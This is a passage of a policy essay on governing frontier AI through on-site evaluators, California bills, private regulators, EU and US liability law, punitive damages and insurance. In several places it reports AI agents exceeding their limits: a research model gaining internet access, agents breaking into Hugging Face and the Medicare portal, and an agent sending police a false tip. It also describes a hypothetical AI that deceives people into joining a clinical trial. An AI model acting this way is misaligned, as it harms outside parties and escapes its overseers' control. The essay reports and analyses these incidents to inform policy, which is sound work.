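With yearly audits, a company can relax a safeguard once the auditor leaves. Stationing evaluators inside the company would fix this. A resident evaluator might also hear about an unreleased model over lunch, or notice that a safety test had been postponed by a month. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it, and an evaluator who finds something alarming has no power to act.

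The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. They can enter any part of the plant without notice, and the commission moves them to another site after a few years so they don't become too close to the staff. Bank supervision shows why moving them is necessary. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its examiners had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. He found that many had become too deferential to the banks where they worked, and one employee told him this had taken only three weeks.

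An evaluator at an AI company would face stronger temptations than a nuclear inspector, because another AI company might offer a much higher salary. A law could require evaluators to rotate between companies, limit their freedom to work for one afterwards, and have a public agency pay them. It would also need to specify who receives their findings.

### The California bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced AB 1, also known as the ASSURE Act. The bill would place third-party auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. It would also let state officials stop a company from training a model in an emergency, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's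 *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026).

AB 1 has a good chance of receiving serious attention, since the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the text of two of the bills, Mowshowitz (2026) supports it, though he expects legislators to fix some technical problems. He also supports SB 27, a more aggressive bill that would limit the share of computing power a company may use for AI research and set minimum spending on safety and security. It would also delay the use of new models for AI research, and could lead to limits on how fast or how far capabilities may advance. The government would decide when to change those limits.

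Mowshowitz says he would not have endorsed SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. That worry is still reasonable, even for someone who agrees with him that the situation is urgent. In the Cruise case, the DMV relied on grounds for suspension already listed in its rules. A power to halt training in an "emergency" should also have grounds listed in advance, along with a quick route to a court and conditions for restarting. Otherwise officials may stop a company for political reasons, or hesitate to use the power when they need it.

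KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that other bills introduced that day would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans. None of these bills is law, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) raises the possibility that Congress could override at least some of them.

### OpenAI stops itself

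According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company voluntarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

No regulator could have reacted as fast, since an outside agency would have needed a report, someone who understood it and probably a lawyer before issuing an order. OpenAI's shutdown system would be valuable under any law, because an order to stop is useless if the company has no quick way to obey it.

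But OpenAI chose when the pause began, what it covered and when it ended. Nobody outside the company had to agree that it had fixed the problem, whereas Cruise had to satisfy the DMV before putting its driverless taxis back on California's roads. The pause did not bind OpenAI's competitors either. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model from November to January has the same limits. Stanton reports that Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. A company under greater financial pressure might have started training in November.

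### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation themselves, because it can protect them from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen.

Sacks had made related arguments in September. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that he presented the alarm about AI as a political ploy for the major players. According to Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, he also asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission. He told CBS News in an interview for *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that fear of AI was "becoming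 a panic".

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that unless its revenue keeps rising at an extraordinary rate, the company needs the industry to remain an "effective oligopoly". Fixed costs also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $1 million evaluation takes 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue at a company that earns $500 million, and 10 per cent at one that earns $10 million.

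Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. He answers the question about permission by arguing that voluntary restraint fails if one company refuses to join. In a passage that Stanton quotes, he argues that a single defector could endanger everyone even if most frontier developers operate safely. This is a good answer to Sacks, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival, but it does not show that Anthropic's version of the rules is right.

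Two critics of the industry instead see the same conflict of interest, and the danger of capture, as a reason for elected governments to write the rules themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

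Legislators can check a proposal for regulatory capture by asking who would gain from each clause. A revenue threshold like the $500 million in the state laws protects start-ups from the heaviest costs. A speed limit could help or hurt the leading company. The leader stays ahead if every company may improve its models by only a certain amount each year, but slower companies can catch up if the law sets one ceiling for the whole industry. Amodei's call to moderate the pace "across the industry" could mean either kind of limit.

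### Licensing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes another way to organise regulation. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious injuries for driverless taxis. It would then license private regulators that showed they could achieve those outcomes. Every company in the industry would have to choose one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and more effective methods, and the government would suspend the licence of any that missed the targets.

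A private regulator could rewrite a test in a week when a new model made it useless. Elected officials would still decide how much risk was acceptable. For the job-screening agent, the required outcome might be a limit on how far any group's selection rate could fall below that of other groups. One private regulator might check this with monthly tests on fictitious CVs, and another by monitoring real results.

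A weakness of private regulation is that companies will prefer a lenient regulator. Suppose a private regulator could earn an extra $5 million a year by lowering its standards, but would lose $40 million if the government then took away its licence. It has a financial reason to stay strict only if the chance of losing the licence is above 12.5 per cent a year (5/40). Officials might catch lowered standards that often for driverless taxis, because an unusual number of injuries would soon show up in accident statistics. With frontier models, a lenient regulator could go many years without a catastrophe and look as good as a strict one.

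This has happened in finance. Banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies that assessed their mortgage securities, and could switch to another agency if they disliked a rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

### SB 813 as first introduced

California's SB 813 became law in 2026 as a voluntary scheme for designating auditors, but the early version, from 2025, was close to a regulatory market. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses that version, in which the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) to certify AI models and applications. Each designation would have expired after three years, and the MRO could then have applied for another.

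An applicant had to submit a plan covering how it would audit developers, how long its certificates would last, and how large an update would require a new one. The attorney general could revoke a designation if the organisation systematically ignored its plan or lost its independence, if a model it had certified caused significant harm, or if changes in technology had made its methods obsolete. Few AI laws or proposals contain anything like that last ground. Under most of them, an auditor can keep using an outdated test as long as it follows the correct procedure.

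Certification would have been voluntary, but companies would have had a strong reason to seek it. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence in court unless the misconduct was intentional. This "certification shield", as the law firm Pillsbury called it, would have protected businesses that used a certified system as well as its developer. The committee gave the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its cars despite noticing serious safety problems. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from that company or the software's developer.

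The committee warned of a "race to the bottom", in which organisations competing for customers would lower their standards. The bill lacked the part of Hadfield and Clark's design meant to prevent this, because the legislature did not set an outcome that officials could measure. The attorney general would have had to judge whether a plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", but the bill did not define "acceptable". He could not have changed a plan, and the organisations would have audited their own independence. Fathom, the group sponsoring the bill, hoped to become one of these organisations.

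Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that AI changes too quickly for a traditional agency and that independent experts could adapt their standards while remaining accountable to the state. That is a fair argument for using private experts, but not for protecting their clients from lawsuits. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company could already tell a court that it had met a good independent standard.

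The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the protection. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but an injured person could have challenged this with evidence. The attorney general would also have had to write minimum requirements and conflict-of-interest rules.

### Staff, expertise and access

The attorney general's office might have struggled to do any of this. The Senate committee doubted that the office could monitor the organisations continuously, and several groups questioned whether it had the money or technical knowledge. Any regulator of frontier AI will have similar problems, because it must compete for staff with some of the richest employers in the world. The AI Office had a little over 125 employees in 2025, and many did work other than enforcement, such as promoting AI in Europe.

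A regulator with full powers can still miss a danger. The US aviation regulator could have refused to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, but key officials did not know how far Boeing had extended the software that later caused two crashes. A power to block a dangerous AI model would be just as ineffective if officials learned of the model's abilities only from its developer. Officials need direct access to the model and to the developer's staff, and enough expertise to recognise when an answer is incomplete.

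In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, describes a conflict he calls the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to control complicated technology, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to check its decisions. In response, American law requires agencies to keep records, give reasons and consult the public. These safeguards make government slower. The US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change a single number in its limit on fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 comments.

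Caputo also describes how the federal government is losing expert staff and agencies are losing their independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo thinks the ruling makes it clearer who is responsible for an agency's decisions. For a federal AI regulator, it would also let a president dismiss an official who refused to license a company the president favoured, or to shut down one the president disliked. Amodei's demand for a defined procedure would help, but officials would still work under a president who could dismiss them.

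Legislators can ease the shortage of money by charging the companies fees, as Illinois does. A regulator with this steady income could offer better salaries. It could also hire specialists for short periods, or borrow them from universities, as long as they had no financial interest in the companies under review.

Caputo suggests that AI itself could help agencies and the people who oversee them. A model could read thousands of pages of a developer's test results, translate them into plain language and point out which assumptions matter most. He wants agencies to document and audit every system they use this way, and to go through a new legal procedure when a significant change to the model amounts to changing the rule it applies. For a regulator of frontier AI, the best models for the job would probably come from the companies it was supervising, so it would need to test whether a developer's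 model was as good at finding faults in that developer's filings as in a rival's.

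## Liability and insurance

A regulator can act only if its officials learn that something has gone wrong. People injured by an AI system often know already, and they can sue without waiting for a regulator. A developer that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to stay careful for as long as anyone uses its product, even long after the product has passed its tests and audits.

### How the prospect of damages changes a developer's decisions

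Liability is better suited than most rules to a product that keeps changing, because it can give a company a reason to fix a fault without any official knowing about the fault or writing a rule against it. Suppose a company sells an agent that adjusts insulin pumps for patients at home. A year after launch, its engineers find a fault with a 2 per cent chance each year of causing injuries worth $50 million. The expected harm is $1 million a year, and a fix would cost $400,000 a year. If the company has to pay for the injuries, the fix saves it money.

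American judges have used much the same calculation to define negligence. In a 1947 case about a barge that sank in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. If the burden is smaller, a defendant that skips the precaution is negligent. On that test, the insulin company would be negligent if it did not fix the fault.

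Now suppose the fix lowers the chance of injury only to 0.5 per cent, leaving expected harm of $250,000 a year. Under negligence law, a company that has made the fix has been careful enough and owes nothing for the remaining injuries. Under strict liability, it pays for those too, so it has a reason to look for a better fix or to sell the agent only to the patients who benefit most. The economist Steven Shavell set out this difference in 1980.

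Both rules depend on victims suing. If only one injured patient in five sues, the company's expected bill for the original fault falls from $1 million to $200,000 a year, and the $400,000 fix no longer saves it money. How much a victim has to prove therefore matters a great deal, because it affects how many sue.

| | Negligence | EU product liability | Strict liability for dangerous activities |
|---|---|---|---|
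| What the victim must prove | The company was careless, and this caused the damage | The product was defective, and this caused the damage | The activity caused the damage |
| Main difficulty with AI | Deciding what a careful developer would have done when methods change every few months | Finding the defect in a system that even its makers don't fully understand | Persuading a court or legislature that AI belongs in this class |
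| Developer's main defence | It took reasonable care | The product was as safe as people could expect, or nobody could have discovered the defect | The damage was not the kind that makes the activity dangerous |

American product liability falls between the first two columns. In many states, someone suing over a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which again raises the question of what a careful company would have done.

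### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU law has held manufacturers liable for defective products since 1985, whether or not they were careless, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by including software in its definition of a product. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the old rules. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

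A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning or acquire new features. Suppose the insulin agent learns from its patients' readings and gradually starts to recommend doses that are too high. Under the 1985 rules, the company could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The new directive removes that defence for defects in software that remains within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, as nearly every developer of a commercial agent can.

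A company can also be liable if the insulin agent becomes unsafe because the company failed to supply an update necessary for safety. The company can't defend itself by arguing that the agent was safe when it left the factory. But releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

The AI company that supplied the agent's model can also be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The patient can claim the full sum from either company and leave the two companies to split it between them. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

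A company can still escape liability through the "development risk" defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge when the product went on the market or while the company still controlled it. This could matter a lot for AI, because researchers keep finding abilities in models after release. But the test is whether anyone could have found the defect, so a developer cannot use the defence merely because it failed to look. Once a researcher publishes a way to detect the fault, a developer that still controls the product can no longer rely on earlier ignorance for later injuries.

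### How a patient would prove a claim

A patient who received too much insulin would probably not know whether the agent, the sensor or the pump was at fault. The directive deals with this in stages:

- The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the dose records and the timing of an update.
- The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, and it can protect trade secrets.
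- If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It does the same if the patient proves an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
- If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is so complex, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the patient shows that what the court presumes is likely.

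The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. Under the third stage, a developer that broke one of the AI Act's requirements may also find it harder to defend a claim for damages. Having met every requirement helps the developer only if complying with the law itself caused the defect.

The patient has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. In any case, she must sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or within 25 years if the injury takes a long time to appear.

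The ten-year limit is a poor fit for software that changes constantly. Suppose the company launches its agent in January 2027 and sends out a harmful update in February 2037. On a literal reading, patients would be too late to claim, although the software that hurt them was only days old. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, so a developer that persuades everyone its updates are minor avoids both a new assessment under the AI Act and a new period of liability. Courts might prevent this by treating each major version as a new product, but the directive doesn't explicitly require them to.

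The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover the loss of a job, so it would not help a nurse whom the job-screening agent had unfairly rejected. It also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with the position of JPMorgan's customers, who bear the losses the bank's AI agent causes. Organisations can't claim for their own losses, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so a health agency whose server an agent had broken into would have to rely on other law.

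### Which countries have adopted the directive

Each member state must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

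Germany has since joined the first group. Its new law is the country's first comprehensive revision of product liability since 1989 and covers apps, cloud services and AI systems regardless of how the developer supplies them, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria published a draft in late October but had not sent a government bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

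In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, and the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

The directive is meant to make the rules uniform, but countries can differ on some points. Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence and Germany will mostly keep it, so a developer could be liable in Finland for a defect but not in Germany. Finland and Sweden have also proposed making it easier to presume a defect in technically complex cases. Reed Smith points out that the directive does not expressly permit these easier conditions, and that courts may have to decide whether they are lawful.

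### The AI Liability Directive that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who have to prove fault under national law. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as one example. The rejected nurse could have asked a court to order the software firm to disclose evidence about the job-screening agent. If it refused, the court would have presumed that the firm had breached its duty of care.

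The proposal would also have helped her prove causation. If she proved that the firm had broken a rule meant to prevent this harm, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had led to the agent's output, the court could have presumed that it did. She would still have had to show that the output cost her the interview. After five years, the Commission would have had to consider whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were also needed.

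The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that political groups that support the Commission's president have since split over whether to revive the proposal. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover the testing and development of AI, when several of the recent break-ins by agents happened. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, has also said repeatedly that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

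The AI Act may well be enough to punish a developer, but its fines don't compensate the people or businesses the developer has harmed. That is a good reason to revive some version of the proposal, but the old text would need changes because it still required claimants to prove fault.

### Court cases in the United States

Liability law in the United States is mostly state law, and courts are already applying it to AI without new statutes. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention, and had bent down to look for his phone. The jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the blame. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, held Tesla liable for about $43 million of that, and added $200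 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge upheld the total award of about $243 million.

The case also shows why victims need access to evidence. Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Without such an expert, a family might never learn what the software detected before an accident.

The verdict came more than six years after the crash. A damages award can still influence how a company builds its next product, but it can't correct a fault quickly.

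Lawsuits over chatbots have raised the question of whether software is a product under American law. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case continue, including product liability claims about the design of the app. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases on undisclosed terms, so the cases leave no ruling for other judges to follow.

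Rejected job applicants have to use discrimination law. A federal court in California has allowed applicants over forty to pursue a joint claim against Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by age.

### Proposals in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide. People could sue a developer for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous product. Deployers could be liable if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also stop developers from using their terms of service to escape liability, and it would let states pass stronger protections.

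A year later, Hawley announced another bill in response to break-ins by AI agents. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a risk, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. If this bill replaced state negligence law, it could leave some victims worse off.

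At a Senate hearing the next day, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He also warned that prosecutors might struggle to use criminal hacking laws, because many require proof of intent and Congress wrote them with human offenders in mind.

Other senators have discussed a federal duty of care. Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). But the draft would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) notes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A House Democrat has circulated a separate draft that would make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

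### Is advanced AI an ultrahazardous activity?

Courts could also apply strict liability without a new statute. American law already imposes it on "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain dangerous even when everyone is careful. Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that advanced AI fits this description because no safeguard can eliminate the risk that a model will attack other computers. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

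Strict liability would also spare a jury from deciding what counts as reasonable care in AI research. Porcaro admits that the argument might fail in court, because the doctrine traditionally applies to physical harm and most break-ins cause financial loss or data theft. Courts also usually exclude activities in common use from strict liability, and more than a billion people use AI. A judge could distinguish between chatting with a model and testing its hacking skills, but would have little precedent for doing so.

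Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as a solution to force AI companies* that support for strict liability is growing, and compares a developer under this rule to the owner of a tiger. The comparison leaves out the benefits of AI to people other than its owner. A developer that pays for all the harm its medical model does, but receives only a small part of the value of the lives it saves, may withdraw a model that does far more good than harm. Similarly, lawsuits drove several American manufacturers of childhood vaccines out of the market in the 1980s. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without proof of fault. Legislators could create a similar fund for useful but risky AI products.

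### What an audit is worth in court

California's SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for designating AI auditors, treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. A developer can cite a good report to argue that it was careful, and an injured person can argue that the auditor missed something.

The bill's first version offered certified companies a near-complete defence, which would have weakened their incentive to stay careful after an audit. If the insulin company had held a certificate under that version when its engineers found the fault, fixing it would have cost $400,000 a year and saved the company nothing in damages. The presumption of due care in a later draft would have been less harmful, but an injured patient would still have had to pay experts to dispute the certificate.

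Judges have long been cautious about accepting an industry's own standards as proof of care. In 1932 Learned Hand ruled against the owners of two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI auditing standards are new and may also omit sensible precautions, so the final version of SB 813 seems right. Companies need some reward for volunteering to be audited, and a report that a jury may find persuasive is a reasonable one.

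### When the harm is larger than the firm

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and its model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million a year. But the victims could collect at most $10 billion, so the developer's expected liability is only $10 million. If p is the chance of the disaster, H the harm and A the company's assets, its expected liability is:

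p × min(H, A)

A safeguard that removed the risk of a disaster for $50 million a year might save society far more than that, but it would save the developer only $10 million a year, because the developer can't pay damages beyond what it owns. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because it makes claims easier to win but doesn't give the company more money to pay them. The worse the possible disaster, the smaller the share of the losses that the developer has a financial reason to prevent.

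Even much smaller harms may exceed what a company can pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after multiple lawsuits from families whose teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed both its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It hopes to find a buyer and will wind down the platform if it can't, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

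Bankruptcy in the United States normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and injured people are usually paid only after lenders who hold security over its assets. They do better if they can also sue a richer company, as the families did with Google. The EU directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. Such a scheme helps victims, but it makes developers more careful only if riskier developers must pay more into it.

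### Gabriel Weil's punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, addresses the problem that a developer cannot pay damages greater than its assets. He would apply strict liability to the most dangerous AI development. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would also add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

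In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part. Ordinary damages would cover the patients' injuries. But the incident would also show that the developer had released a system that deceives people to reach its goal. A more capable system with the same tendency might do far more damage.

On the earlier figures, the developer's assets cover $10 million of the $100 million in expected harm each year, and victims bear the other $90 million. Suppose a near miss of the same kind has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year. If a court awards $900 million in punitive damages each time, the expected cost to the developer is 0.1 × $900 million, or $90 million a year. The developer then faces the full $100 million, so the $50 million safeguard is worth buying.

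The court would have to estimate a probability that nobody knows. If the true chance of disaster were 0.01 per cent, the right award would be $90 million, and experts for the two sides could easily disagree by more than that factor of ten. Weil's formula is still useful for asking the right question, but the size of the award could depend on which expert the jury believed.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the near miss caused $1 million of damage, an award of nine times that would be $9 million, a hundredth of what the formula requires. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, whereas Weil would award them even against a careful developer. A legislature could change that rule and write the formula into a statute,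 but the developer would probably still challenge the award under the Constitution.

Many near misses injure no one, so usually no one can sue over them. Kahn describes an internal Anthropic agent that tried to fill in visa applications on a US State Department website and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The applications were incomplete and the police system flagged the tip as spam, so no one had much to claim damages for.

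The most worrying objection is that large awards would discourage developers from finding and reporting near misses. Anthropic learned of those incidents by searching old logs, and OpenAI discovered in much the same way that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. A company that might owe $900 million for each discovery would have a strong reason to search less. Weil's proposal would work better alongside compulsory log searches and heavy penalties for concealment. It also can't prevent a catastrophe that happens without an earlier serious incident.

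### Compulsory insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

Legislators could instead require developers to carry insurance. Suppose the developer with $10 billion in assets had to buy cover for $40 billion of harm. With a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, the insurer would expect to pay $40 million a year and would charge at least that much. The developer's own expected liability of $10 million would bring the total to $50 million, just enough to justify the safeguard. With cover of only $300 million, the total would be $10.3 million. In either case, insurance adds to the incentive only if the insurer can see whether the developer has installed the safeguard. If it can't, the premium will stay the same and the developer will save only its own $10 million by installing it.

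The United States has had a compulsory insurance scheme for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when private insurers would offer no more than $60 million of cover. Today each large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge for legal costs. Owners pay these contributions in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this second layer comes to roughly $15.8 billion, bringing total cover to $16.3 billion.

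In a serious release of radiation, owners also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. In return, the act limits the industry's liability, and Congress has promised to consider further compensation above that limit. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the industry has never had to use the second layer. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 23 trillion yen, or about $150 billion, roughly nine times the total American coverage.

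Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, recommended in 2024 that governments adapt this model for AI developers, with strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance. Shared responsibility would give developers a reason to watch one another, because one company's carelessness could cost all of them money. But a pool of five developers with $10 billion each could pay at most $50 billion, half the cost of the disaster in the example, and paying it would ruin all five. A catastrophe might also destroy the value of every AI company just as contributions came due. The larger technology groups could pay more, but they would object to insuring start-ups whose safety they didn't control.

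### How insurers treat AI

Insurers have responded to AI partly by refusing to cover it. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A hospital's general policy may therefore not cover an AI agent's mistakes after its next renewal, so the new terms are worth checking.

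Other insurers see a business opportunity. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with Lloyd's of London insurers that in effect covers drift. It can pay out if a system deteriorates after the insurer has assessed it, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up founded to insure AI agents, combines cover with audits against its own safety standard, which it updates every quarter.

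Frontier developers are harder to insure. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.3 per cent of a $100 billion disaster. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers can absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault in a single model that causes thousands of losses at once. Insurers normally rely on most of their clients not making large claims in the same year, and they can't rely on this when the clients all use the same model.

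### Can insurers act as private regulators?

Insurers have improved safety before. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler company combined insurance for American factories with regular inspections of their boilers, and its inspectors' advice helped establish engineering standards. An insurer has an advantage over an auditor paid by the developer because it loses money if it overlooks a danger. It can also revise its conditions at each yearly renewal, much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

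Insurance has a less encouraging record in computer security. For years, insurers sold cyber policies while asking clients for little more than a questionnaire. Many began to require basic protections, such as a second login step, only after ransomware caused heavy losses around 2020. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) argues that insurers often do little to make their clients safer, because inspections are expensive, competitors can copy what an insurer learns, and raising the price or excluding the risk is usually easier.

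Insurers could become useful regulators for ordinary failures of AI. Thousands of hospitals and employers may eventually use similar agents, and insurers would soon learn from their claims which products cause the most trouble. An insurer could then offer a hospital group a lower premium for testing its job-screening agent each time the agent gets a new model.

Insurers would take far longer to learn about catastrophes from claims. Suppose an insurer covers five frontier developers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a disaster every year. It would wait twenty years on average for the first claim, or two hundred if the true chance were 0.1 per cent, and until then it couldn't tell from its claims which figure was right. It would have to rely on the same tests and audits as everyone else. Nuclear insurers have a similar problem. They inspect American power stations themselves, but the government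 also keeps inspectors on site and can shut a reactor down.

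## Where the law's categories do not fit autonomous agents

A court, regulator or insurer usually has to know what a product is for, when it went on sale and who made it. These facts are easy to establish for a toaster, but harder for an agent that takes on many kinds of task, starts work inside its developer's company, and relies on parts from several suppliers.

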